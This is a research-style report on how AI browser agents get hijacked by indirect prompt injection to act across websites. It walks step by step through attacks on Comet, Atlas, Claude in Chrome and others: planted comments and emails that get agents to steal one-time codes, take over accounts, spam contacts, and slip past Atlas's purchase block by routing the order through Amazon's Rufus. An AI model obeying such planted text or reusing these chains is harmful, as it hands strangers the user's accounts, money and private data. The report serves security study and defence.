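# Chained cross-site actions by AI agents and privilege escalation across domains

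## Websites, sign-ins and an agent that acts on all of them

A browser agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Several companies now ship agentic browsers, which are browsers or browser extensions with such an agent built in. The user types a request, such as to summarize a page or book the cheaper of two flights, and the agent visits as many websites as it needs to. It often works in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, a shop and the accounts system at work.

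This arrangement creates a security problem that does not depend on a flaw in any one website. Someone who can add text to a page the agent reads, for instance by posting a comment or editing a shared document, may be able to make the agent act on a different website in the user's name. They may even gain access to the user's account there. Browsers have long had rules against websites interfering with one another, but the agent can do all this without breaking them.

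### How a browser keeps sites apart

Browsers separate pages by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. `https://example.com/doc.html` and `https://example.com/target.html` share an origin because the path after the host name doesn't count. *Same Origin Policy*, a page from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of `http://example.com/doc.html` and `https://example.com/target.html`, which have different origins because the first uses the scheme http and port 80, and the second uses https and port 443. The browser therefore refuses one page access to the other, even though the schemes differ by only one letter.

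A domain is a registered name, such as example.com, and can contain several origins. `https://www.example.com` and `https://login.example.com` are different origins, but web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"*, a guide for web developers, classes them as the same site because they differ only in their subdomains. Browsers isolate pages by origin, but people usually think of an account as belonging to a domain.

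When a user signs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with later requests to that site. The site treats any request with a valid cookie as coming from the user. This signed-in state is called a session. The browser chooses which cookies to attach mainly based on the request's destination. As PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains, a request from one origin to another can carry the destination's session cookies, so the response may contain anything the user could see there. Without other protections, a malicious page could fetch the user's mailbox and read it.

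The same-origin policy stops a script from one origin reading the pages or data of another. W3C warns that there is no single same-origin policy, because different parts of the browser have their own versions, but the broad principle is that one origin may send information to another and may not receive information from it. A page can link to another origin, display its images and submit a form to it, but can't read what comes back. However, a page may also run scripts from other origins, so a site can't rely on the policy to keep secret any data that happens to parse as a script.

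Browsers let one site send requests to another, despite the abuse this permits, because the web depends on links between sites. If they banned this, each origin could link only to itself.

These restrictions apply to scripts in pages. They don't restrict the user, who can freely read a phone number on one site and type it into another. A user who does this presumably has their own reasons, and the whole design depends on that assumption.

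### The agent's loop

An agent operates the browser in the user's place. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle it follows. The agent sends the current page's content and the user's task to the language model, the model returns an instruction, such as to click a particular button, and the agent carries it out. The cycle then repeats on the resulting page. Some agents read the page's underlying structure, others a screenshot, and some both. In each case, the content includes whatever strangers have put on the page, such as comments, forum posts and advertisements.

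Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a thread on `forum.example`, and the same browser holds a session at `billing.example`. A chain of actions could then go like this:

1. The agent opens the thread and passes its text to the model along with the task. One comment, written by a stranger, presents a change of settings at `billing.example` as part of the job.
2. The model chooses to open the settings page. The browser goes there just as it would if the user had typed the address, attaches the session cookie and receives the user's own settings.
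3. The agent passes this page to the model. The model's next choice now draws on material from both sites: the comment supplies the value to enter, and the settings page supplies the form.
4. The model fills in the form and presses the button. The browser submits a form from `billing.example` to `billing.example`, inside the user's session.

The browser allows each of these requests. No script on the forum read anything at the billing service, and the decisive submission, in step 4, stays within one origin. Information crossed between origins as text in the model's input, which the same-origin policy doesn't govern. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, therefore describes the agent itself as a channel between origins that the browser otherwise separates.

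An agent can carry a stranger's instructions into a private account and carry private data out of it. In the example, content on the forum affects what the agent does on the billing service. After reading the user's invoices, the agent could also go back to the forum and post them in a reply, which the browser would treat as an ordinary comment from a signed-in user.

How bad this is depends on which sessions the agent holds, which varies considerably between agents. Shapira and colleagues find the greatest exposure in agents that run as browser extensions, because these work in the user's own browser and inherit its active sessions. An agent that launches a fresh browser on the user's machine starts with no cookies, though it may sign in during the task. Other agents run on a remote machine, away from the user's files and saved passwords, but some, such as OpenAI's Operator, let the user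 enter credentials and keep the resulting state from one session to the next. Running remotely protects the user's computer but not the accounts the user has signed the agent in to.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than the web. Norman Hardy named it in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler on a commercial timesharing service, where many customers shared one computer.

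A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use in a file in the system directory SYSX, so it had permission to write in that directory. The same directory contained the service's billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. One customer named that file as the place for the debugging output. The customer had no right to write there, but the request to open the file came from the compiler, so the operating system checked the compiler's permission and opened it. The output wiped out the billing records.

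The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that holds one party's authority and is led by another to misuse it. Ambient authority, which is permission that applies to any request a program makes, no matter who chose what the request is for, made this possible without a break-in. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system that it was writing to the statistics file on the service's authority and to the debugging file on the customer's.

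One solution is to use capabilities, references that both identify an object and carry permission to act on it. The customer would then give the compiler a file the customer had already opened, instead of a file name. A customer who couldn't open the billing file would therefore be unable to pass it to the compiler.

The best-known confused deputy on the web is the browser. In cross-site request forgery, a user who is signed in at a bank visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send the bank a transfer request. The browser attaches the bank's cookie to the request. The same-origin policy stops the malicious page from reading the bank's reply, but the bank has already sent the money. The request carries the authority of the user's session, even though a site with no authority chose the recipient and the amount.

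Websites have a good defence against this. The bank puts an unpredictable token in its own transfer form and rejects any submission without it. A malicious page can't guess the token, and the same-origin policy stops it from reading the token from the bank's form. A valid token therefore shows that the request came from the bank's own page.

The token in a form doesn't show who decided to send the request. This hardly matters in ordinary browsing, since someone who fills in the bank's form on the bank's page has normally decided to send it. But an agent, as Hossen points out, opens the real page, receives the real form with the token inside and submits it, so the defence can't distinguish the agent's request from the user's. A related protection, the SameSite setting, keeps cookies off many requests that begin on other sites. It fails here too, because the agent's submission begins on the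 service's own page.

Hossen considers clickjacking a closer parallel. In clickjacking, the attacker loads a genuine page inside a disguised frame, and the user's own click lands on a genuine button. Sites prevent this by refusing to load inside other sites' frames. This defense doesn't work against an agent either, because the agent opens the page directly, without a frame.

The comparison with Hardy's compiler is too harsh on agents in one respect. The compiler would always write to whatever file the customer named, but a language model may notice that a forum comment is a strange reason to change a billing setting, and decline. Whether an agent is fooled is therefore partly an empirical question, and how often it happens can vary between models. The agent's authority is still ambient, so if the model follows the comment, nothing in the session limits it to what the user wanted.

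### Chains and escalations

Two terms need exact definitions, because people often run together several things that can go wrong here.

A *cross-site chain* is a sequence of agent actions in which content from one origin determines an action on, or a disclosure from, another. "Determines" is best read as meaning that the action or disclosure would have been different had the content been different. A chain doesn't require an attacker and can be legitimate, as when a user asks an agent to copy a delivery address from an email into a shop's order form. Forbidding all such chains would remove much of the appeal of browser agents.

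*Cross-site privilege escalation* is an outcome that a hostile chain may or may not have. Write the attacker's access as a set of pairs (domain, permission), counting only permissions over the user's data and accounts. An attacker's own account at the user's mail provider doesn't count, and neither does the ability to post on a public forum. Let *A*₀ be this set before the agent runs and *A*₁ the set afterwards. Then:

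> The run ends in cross-site privilege escalation if *A*₁ contains some pair (*d*, *p*) and *A*₀ contains no pair with the domain *d*.

This means the attacker now has access on a domain where they had none before. In each of the three cases that will test this, the attacker starts with *A*₀ = ∅ and has written a comment on `recipes.example`.

In a **forged purchase**, the comment leads the agent to order a blender from `shop.example` with the user's saved card. This is a chain, and the user loses money, but *A*₁ is still empty. The attacker can't sign in at the shop, see the order or place another one without steering the agent again. No escalation has taken place, even if the attacker is the seller.

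**A leaked address.** The agent reads the user's home address on the shop's account page and posts it in a reply on the recipe site. Again there is a chain, this time one with a disclosure. The attacker has learned something and can't unlearn it, but has no permission at the shop: if the user moves house, the attacker can't go and look up the new address. So *A*₁ = ∅ once more. This verdict depends on what leaks. If the agent posts a password or a one-time sign-in code, and the attacker can use it to get in, then *A*₁ contains (`shop.example`, full control of the account) and the leak has become an escalation. (It was a one-time password that researchers from the browser company Brave extracted in their 2025 demonstration against Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser.)

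**An approved access grant.** Many services let outside applications request access to a user's account. The user approves the request on the service's own page, usually by pressing a button. This approval is called a consent grant. Suppose the comment leads the agent to press that button at `billing.example` for an application that the attacker runs. Now *A*₁ = {(`billing.example`, read the account)}, or whatever else the grant covers. This is the plainest form of escalation and the one Hossen tested experimentally. The attacker may have registered the application with the service beforehand, but registration alone gives no access to anyone's account, so *A*₀ was empty.

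Escalation differs from other outcomes because the attacker's access can outlast the run. Even if the user closes the browser, the attacker's application will go on reading the account until somebody notices and revokes the grant. Escalation as defined here is not necessarily the most harmful outcome, since a forged purchase of a car does more damage than a grant to read someone's playlists.

It also leaves out some cases that still deserve attention as ordinary privilege escalation. For example, a colleague who can already edit one shared file at `docs.example` might use text in that file to make the agent give them access to a private folder there. The colleague gains a new permission, but on a domain where they already had one.

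### Indirect prompt injection, and how often it works

All the hostile examples so far assume that a stranger's text can change what the agent does. In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content that the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

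The weakness arises because the user's task and the stranger's comment both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out from that text which one to follow. Shapira and colleagues found that injected text is especially effective when it resembles helpful guidance for the task. Open-ended requests make injection easier, because the agent plans its own steps and an extra one looks natural.

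Most of the evidence here on how often prompt injection still succeeds concerns Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic publishes detailed figures. It therefore comes from a developer reporting on its own product. The strongest result for browser agents is from July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. That software adds safeguards around the model, including programs that scan what the agent reads for injected instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions. According to Anthropic's September system card, Fable 5.1 did at least as well as its predecessor, Fable 5, in every kind of environment tested, including browser use.

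Progress has been fast, if the numbers are even roughly comparable. In November 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against the bare model and 1.4 percent of the time against the model with improved safeguards. In May 2026 Anthropic had professional attackers target Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that it had kept out of training, and VentureBeat put the share hijacked before safeguards engaged at 31 percent. The figures of 8, 31 and 0 percent shouldn't be read as a trend, because the attackers differed and only the 0 percent figure includes safeguards.

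Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of 2.3 percent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also keep trying and reuse what works, so their attacks are not a random sample.

An attack's chance of success depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, so a success rate reported without an attempt count tells us very little. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, which is closely related to browsing. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly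 have succeeded, so some of the test cases were presumably resistant to everything the attacker tried.

Measured success rates also depend on which attacks are used. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a benchmark of prompt injections that people devised in public competitions. It covers coding, the use of software tools and graphical computer use, but not browsers specifically. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts. In its September card, Anthropic reports 4.8 percent for the same model on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Fable 5.1 did better on the larger version, with attack success rates of 0.1 percent after one attempt, 0.7 percent after ten and 1.0 percent after fifteen, even without safeguards specific to prompt injection. It was most vulnerable in graphical computer use, where the rate was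 4.1 percent after fifteen attempts.

Other developers' models fare much worse in the same comparison. Attacks on the strongest of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded 9.2 percent of the time after fifteen attempts, and the rate for most others was between 24 and 53 percent. Claude's scores therefore offer little assurance about other companies' browser agents, and they don't hold for every Claude model. In June 2026, Hossen's injected notes succeeded in all 73 undefended runs, on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports that researchers at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 were still hijacking released products with calendar invitations and emails.

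## From a public comment to a signed-in mailbox: attacks shown on released products

Success rates measure how often a model follows planted text, but not what the attacker gains when it does. The best evidence of what attackers gain comes from security researchers who built complete attacks on released browsers and published them step by step.

### The one-time code in Comet

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* showed how a comment on Reddit could lead to the takeover of a user's account at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. This attack is one of the earliest of its kind and still the easiest to follow. Chaikin and Sahib worked for Brave, which was building an agent into its own browser and had examined Comet for comparison.

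In the demonstration, a user opened a Reddit thread and clicked Comet's button for summarizing the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet fed part of the page to its language model without separating the page's text from the user's request, and the model carried out the instructions. The attack relied on Perplexity's sign-in method, which lets people log in with an email address and a one-time code sent to that address.

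| Step | Origin | Authority used | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the comment | Reddit | None beyond the right to read a public page | Influence over the agent's next actions |
| The agent opens the account page and reads the user's email address | Perplexity | The user's Perplexity session | Nothing yet |
| The agent enters the address in the sign-in form, and Perplexity emails a code | A variant of Perplexity's host name, which counts as a separate origin | None, since anyone may type an address there | Nothing yet |
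| The agent opens the mailbox and reads the code | Gmail | The user's Gmail session | Nothing yet |
| The agent posts the address and the code in a reply to the comment | Reddit | The user's Reddit session | The address and a working code |
| The attacker signs in from their own computer | Perplexity | The code | Control of the account |

The fault was in Comet, which followed instructions in a stranger's comment and acted on them in three of the user's sessions. Every site worked as designed. Reddit displayed a comment and later accepted a reply from a signed-in member. Perplexity showed an account page to the account's owner and sent a code to an address typed into its sign-in form, as it would for anyone. Gmail showed its user an email. The browser's separation of origins also worked. The user was already signed in at Perplexity's usual address, so the agent had to go to a variant of the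 host name where the existing session didn't apply.

The attacker got only the contents of one Gmail message, but that was enough for a cross-site privilege escalation at Perplexity, because Perplexity treats anyone who can read the mailbox as the owner of the account. The same steps could be used against any other service that signs people in this way.

The attack also works only if the service accepts the code in a different browser from the one that requested it. A service could refuse such codes, but this would stop only the simplest version of the attack. An attacker who knows the victim's email address can request a code from their own computer and use the agent just to read it. The security company Zenity later took over a Slack account this way.

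Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and put in a fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On August 13 another test suggested the patch worked, and Brave published on August 20. Chaikin and Sahib later added a note to their post saying that more testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again.

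Brave went on to find similar problems in other products, so Sahib argues in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that this was not one company's carelessness. He also writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released ChatGPT Atlas, its agentic browser, in October 2025. Those measures evidently weren't sufficient, because soon after the launch several researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the Atlas agent (Fortune, 2025).

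### How small weaknesses add up

Each step in the Comet attack looks harmless by itself. An email address is not much of a secret, and a one-time code belongs in the user's own mailbox. In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which presents a way of analyzing such attacks that explains why the combination is so much worse than its parts. It covers tests of several agentic browsers but doesn't name them, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree on when to publish. Outsiders therefore can't check which products the results apply to.

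The analysis centers on the agent's context, meaning the conversation and other material that the model works from. Trail of Bits distinguishes four ways in which data can improperly cross the context's boundary:

- **Injection:** untrusted text from outside enters the context.
- **Context in:** private data from a website or the user's browsing history enters the context.
- **Reverse context in:** data from the context changes something on a website or in the browser, for instance by signing the user in.
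- **Context out:** data from the context leaves in a request that an outsider can observe.

Injection alone lets an attacker mislead the user. Trail of Bits, for example, got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Context in and context out can each occur in ordinary use, as when an assistant reads the user's mail on request or opens a web page. Injection and context out together let the attacker extract the conversation. With context in as well, the attacker can choose which private data to fetch before sending it out.

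One of the firm's tests combined all three. Planted text led the agent to open a service where the user was signed in, find the user's name, put it into a web address and visit that address. Whoever runs the server there can read the name in the server's log, so the agent doesn't need to post a message or fill in a form. Context out is very hard to remove from a browser agent because almost any agent that can choose which page to open can send data this way.

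Personalized search results can expose private data too, without the agent taking it from an account page. In another test, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, inferred the user's city from the results and passed it on in the same way.

Trail of Bits used "reverse context in" to sign a user in to an attacker's account. Its test page contained a sign-in link for that account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and signed them in without their knowledge. Anything the user then typed or uploaded would go to the attacker's account, so they might hand over private information even though the attack is not a privilege escalation.

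In these terms, the Comet attack consists of one injection (the comment), two cases of context in (the address and the code), one of reverse context in (filling in the sign-in form) and one of context out (the reply on Reddit). This version of the attack fails if any of these steps is removed. But an engineer who looked only at Gmail's part would see an owner reading their own email and find nothing to fix. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of sites. An agent signed in to ten sites has 90 ways to read from one and act on another, and no single site's security team is responsible for any of these pairs.

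Attackers can also combine injection with ordinary software flaws. According to Trail of Bits, many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Planted text could lead an agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw, and the attacker might then control the whole browser.

### Zenity's attacks on five products

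Zenity presented the broadest set of demonstrations on August 5, 2026, at Black Hat in Las Vegas. The attacks targeted Atlas, Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, and Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports a total of more than 20 security issues.

Zenity sells security for AI agents and has announced $125 million in funding. Its overview of the attacks, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. The company benefits when these attacks look alarming, so its more sweeping claims deserve some skepticism. The attack demonstrations do have some outside support, since OpenAI acknowledged the risk and Google patched the flaws Zenity reported to it.

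Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks that start with a comment under a popular post on X. In one, the user asks Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment leads the agent to the attacker's website, which presents extra tasks as part of the signup. The agent then opens WhatsApp Web in the user's session, reads the contact list and sends everyone on it a phishing message.

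The attacker gains a sender whom the recipients trust, which may be more useful to a fraudster than access to the user's WhatsApp account. The attacker still can't open that account, so this isn't an escalation. Gulf News reports that the message asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too. The attack could therefore spread on its own, at least among contacts who also gave the task to a vulnerable agent.

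The Amazon attack begins the same way but aims for a forged purchase. The agent goes to Amazon, puts items in the cart and changes the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas stopped at the final purchase button every time, and the researchers spent a couple of days trying to get past this without success. OpenAI had written this limit into the program's code rather than leaving it to the model's judgment.

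The researchers instead had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. Rufus had read no injected text. It simply took a request that seemed to come from the customer and used the customer's authority to fulfill it, which makes it a second confused deputy. OpenAI's limit covered the button, and Amazon had provided another way to buy. (According to SC Media, the researchers convinced Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox. Zenity Labs' own account is less dramatic: the order was for a tablet, and Rufus wrongly described it as an Xbox.)

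The attack on Claude in Chrome resembles the Comet one more closely. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the user asks Claude to summarize their latest emails, and one of these contains planted instructions. The Slack takeover then proceeds as follows:

1. Claude runs the attacker's script inside the Gmail page, in the user's session.
2. The script sends the user's email address to the attacker's server.
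3. A second browser, which the attacker controls, enters that address on Slack's sign-in page.
4. Slack emails a confirmation code to the user.
5. The script reads the code in the mailbox and forwards it, and the attacker signs in.

The researchers also took over an account at X through its password reset, and one at Claude.ai through an emailed sign-in link.

This design has two advantages for the attacker over the Comet version. First, Comet's model had to choose every step and might have refused at any of them, whereas Claude only has to run one script, which does the rest without further input from the model. Second, the user's agent never visits Slack, so blocking it from Slack's website would not have stopped the attack. The attacker needed the user's browser only for access to the mailbox.

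Zenity Labs used the same technique to share every file in the user's Google Drive with its own account, with permission to edit. This is also an escalation, and the access remains even after the user changes their password and ends every session. In the mode where Claude asks before acting, the user had to approve a plan that listed Google Drive, so this version of the attack is a little less automatic than the "zero human intervention" that Zenity advertises.

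Another attack targeted private code repositories on GitHub and began with fabricated entries in the browser's history. An attacker's page can plant these entries after one click by the user or the agent, and the agent later treats them as facts about the user. Published accounts of the result differ. According to Zenity's overview, Atlas added the attacker to a private repository, while SC Media reports that Atlas made the user's private repositories public. Both would be escalations if the attacker previously had no access to the user's data on GitHub, but the second would expose the code to everyone.

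Planted history stays until the user clears it, so the agent may act on it later, during an unrelated task. In the Comet attack, by contrast, the user could at least have connected the summary with the strange reply on Reddit. Zenity also used planted history to make Gemini delete live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account and to make Edge leak the user's browsing history.

Attacks on Comet could also reach beyond websites. A malicious calendar invitation could lead its agent to read files on the user's computer, or to take over the user's 1Password account if the password manager's browser extension was unlocked. The account takeover is an especially bad form of escalation because the vault may contain the passwords to the user's other accounts.

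### How the vendors responded

SC Media reports that Google was the only one of the five vendors to patch everything Zenity had reported, and that it paid the researchers a $1,000 bounty. Between them, the other four said that they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, didn't think some were worth fixing, or had seen some before. The news site CTech reports that some vendors issued fixes and others regarded the behavior as intended. Neither breakdown shows what Microsoft did.

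Perplexity fixed the browser problem behind the 1Password attack before Zenity made it public in March 2026. 1Password agreed that the cause was in Comet, not in its own software. Perplexity also blocked the agent's access to local files, but Zenity says it found and reported two ways around the block. By August, according to SC Media, Perplexity had fixed the file-access flaw.

Anthropic didn't treat the findings as a vulnerability that needed fixing. Zenity Labs reported the Claude attack on December 27, 2025, and the report was closed a month later as "informative." HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic, closed a second report, on the account takeovers, as a duplicate. Anthropic then said the second report fell outside its disclosure program. Zenity Labs wrote in August that the risks persisted, although Anthropic had reported in July that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in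 129 scenarios. Both claims may be true, because Zenity Labs doesn't name the model it used, and a different attack on a different model could succeed where Anthropic's test attacks failed.

OpenAI and Zenity disagree about whether Atlas got a fix. Zenity Labs reported the WhatsApp and Amazon attacks on January 11, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report on February 17. In August, Zenity Labs wrote that there was no patch, because the attacks use what an agentic browser is designed to do. But The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue". An update could well have made the attacks harder without removing the underlying weakness. Only a retest of the updated browser would show how much it helped.

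Atlas should no longer be available, since OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that it would stop working on August 9, 2026, four days after the Black Hat talk. OpenAI had planned the announcement for July 9, so the talk can't have prompted the decision, and the company gives no security reason for it. OpenAI moved Atlas's agent functions into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, with support for signing in to accounts, so users of the new app can still give an agent access to several accounts at once. The spokesperson said that the protections added to Atlas extend to the ChatGPT app's browsing features, and how well the agent resists these attacks depends on those protections.

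### What a demonstration can prove

A single successful run proves that an attack is possible despite the same-origin policy and the sites' own sign-in rules, but it provides very little evidence of how often the attack would work. Zenity Labs spent days adjusting its attacks on Atlas and published the versions that succeeded, without a success rate. Brave and Trail of Bits didn't publish success rates for their attacks either.

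Even a low success rate might be enough for an attack planted in public. If 100,000 people view a thread, 1 percent of them have an agent read it, and the attack works on one in fifty of those agents, a single comment would produce 20 victims. These numbers are invented, and the demonstrations don't supply real ones. The number of victims also depends on how many people use such agents and whether they are signed in to the sites the attack targets. Gulf News describes adoption as modest so far, partly because the agents are slow, and low adoption limits the harm for now.

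Researchers staged all the attacks described here, and their accounts identify no victims outside tests. Zenity Labs still distinguishes an "interesting research finding" from a "real-world exploit," although it thinks the gap is closing fast. Incident databases can blur this distinction. *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, treats the spamming of WhatsApp contacts as harm directly caused by the flaws. It also calls the attack a proof of concept, so the entry is not evidence of criminal use.

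Real cases could be hard to recognize. After the Comet attack, Reddit's records would show a signed-in user replying to a comment, and Gmail's would show the owner opening an email. A victim might well notice a hijacked account or an order sent to a stranger, but would have little reason to connect it with a page they asked an agent to summarize. So a lack of reported victims would be only weak evidence that nobody is using these attacks.

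## Tests of whether agentic browsers keep websites apart

An attack like the one on Comet works only if the model follows the planted text and the browser lets the agent carry out its instructions. Vendors seem to have worked mostly on keeping the model from following planted text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, assumed that some injections will succeed and studied which of the browser's barriers between websites still hold when one does.

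### What the agents could read and do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built web pages about an invented person called Alice, in which each piece of text named a different animal. The main page said that Alice likes cats, and a frame inside it (a second page displayed within the first) said that she likes horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Other animals marked text in a second tab, hidden text, and text that appeared only if the browser sent the user's cookie.

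The pages were on two domains, so the researchers could load the frame from either the main page's origin or a different one. They also checked whether each agent would type into a page. In the last test, which was deliberately simple, the user told the agent to follow a page's instructions, which were to enter two words.

| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks | Follows the page's instructions in the simple test |
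|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode off | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode on | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
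| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

A "yes" required only one successful attempt, while a "no" required at least three failures in fresh conversations. A "no" therefore doesn't prove that the agent couldn't do something. In Firefox, the limit is clearly built into the program. The agent gets a page's text only when the user presses a summary button, and the resulting prompt, which the user can see, leaves out frames. The limit is less certain in Atlas with Agent Mode off, which sometimes included a frame's content in its summaries in early trials but later stopped. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model was withholding the content, and an attacker might be able to persuade a model to include it.

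The origin of content made almost no difference to whether the agents read it. Each product read either all frames or none, regardless of their origin. Gemini read them all, although in December 2025 Google had described limits on which origins its agent may use. Only Comet applied the usual same-origin rule to tabs, reading a second tab from the same origin but not one from a different origin. Copilot in Edge read no frames but read every open tab without asking.

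All the agents had the signed-in user's view of pages, though in Atlas's Agent Mode the user first had to turn this on. They can therefore carry content from private pages between sites.

### Data theft between a page and a frame

Roesner and Kohlbrenner turned these abilities into a working theft on Atlas, with Agent Mode on and their own test pages on both sides. In the first version, the outer page belongs to the attacker:

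1. The user visits the attacker's page, which displays a page from another site in a frame.
2. The user asks the agent to summarize what is on the screen.
3. The agent reads both pages, including the attacker's planted text.
4. Following that text, the agent types its summary into a form on the attacker's page.
5. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the framed page's content.

The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the attacker's page from reading the frame, but the agent read it on the attacker's behalf and copied the content across origins.

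This version works only when the private page allows other sites to frame it and the browser sends the user's cookies with the framed request. Many sites now refuse framing to protect against clickjacking, and this also stops the theft.

In the second, more worrying version, the outer page is legitimate and the frame is hostile. Ads often load in frames, and a site can sell that space to strangers because the frame can't read the page around it. In the test on Atlas, text in the frame led the agent to copy the outer page's content into the frame. Blocking other sites from framing the outer page doesn't prevent this attack, and the page will usually have a full session because the user chose to visit it.

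Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini, Claude and Comet could also read across origins and type into pages, but their attempted injection failed on all three. They deliberately kept the attempt crude because they were not studying how to improve injections, so the three models' refusals are weak evidence that a more careful attacker would fail.

### Forged actions and false memories

Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe two other attacks, with weaker evidence. One is action forgery, in which content from one origin makes the agent act on another, such as by filling in and submitting a form. Their only demonstration of it was partial. In Claude in Chrome, a frame's instructions led Claude to run a script that added a line of text to the outer page, but only after the user had told it to go ahead.

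Of the agents Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, only Claude would run its own scripts inside pages, including in frames from other origins. A script can do more on a page than typing and clicking can, and Zenity Labs' Slack takeover used this ability inside Gmail. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the prerequisites for action forgery in Atlas, Gemini and Comet as well.

The other attack, memory poisoning, doesn't need an injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes carried statements from one site into later conversations about another. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list seven animals that Alice liked, collected from pages the researchers had visited. A hostile page with a false statement about Alice might have added another animal to the list.

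A more serious version would use a fake bank page that lists a false phone number. The agent might recognize the page as a fraud while reading it, but weeks later give the user that number as the bank's. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try this attack, but they did see ChatGPT mix up which tab a fact had come from, which is the kind of mistake the attack would exploit.

### What the vendors said

All the vendors received the results more than 60 days before publication. The researchers described the replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't contain a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Perplexity hadn't replied by publication. The paper says Firefox hadn't replied either, but the researchers' website lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied.

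OpenAI's reason makes sense for sorting bug reports, since a complete attack proves that a problem is real. But OpenAI is treating the injection as the flaw and the agent's reach across sites as normal. Roesner and Kohlbrenner think the reach is the problem, because no vendor can promise that injections will always fail. OpenAI had conceded a month or two before the tests that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so it has reason to care what an agent can read when an injection succeeds, even if nobody has yet submitted one.

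The paper concludes that users should avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give milder advice on their website, which they updated in April 2026. They urge caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome, and consider Brave, Edge and Firefox safer because their agents do less. Microsoft funded part of the research through gifts, which is a reason to check Edge's rating against the test results. The results mostly support the rating, except for Edge's free access to tabs.

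### How often private data crosses

These tests showed which routes were open but not how often data would travel along them. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure that.

In each run of the main test, the user first asks the agent for something private from a source page, such as the delivery address for their latest order from a shop. The user then opens a destination page on another site and asks for something harmless, such as a short reply to a comment. The destination page contains planted instructions to reveal the delivery address. The address is still in the agent's record of the session, so the agent can leak it without going back to the shop. This attack is easier than the Comet attack, where the agent had to open several sites to collect what the attacker wanted.

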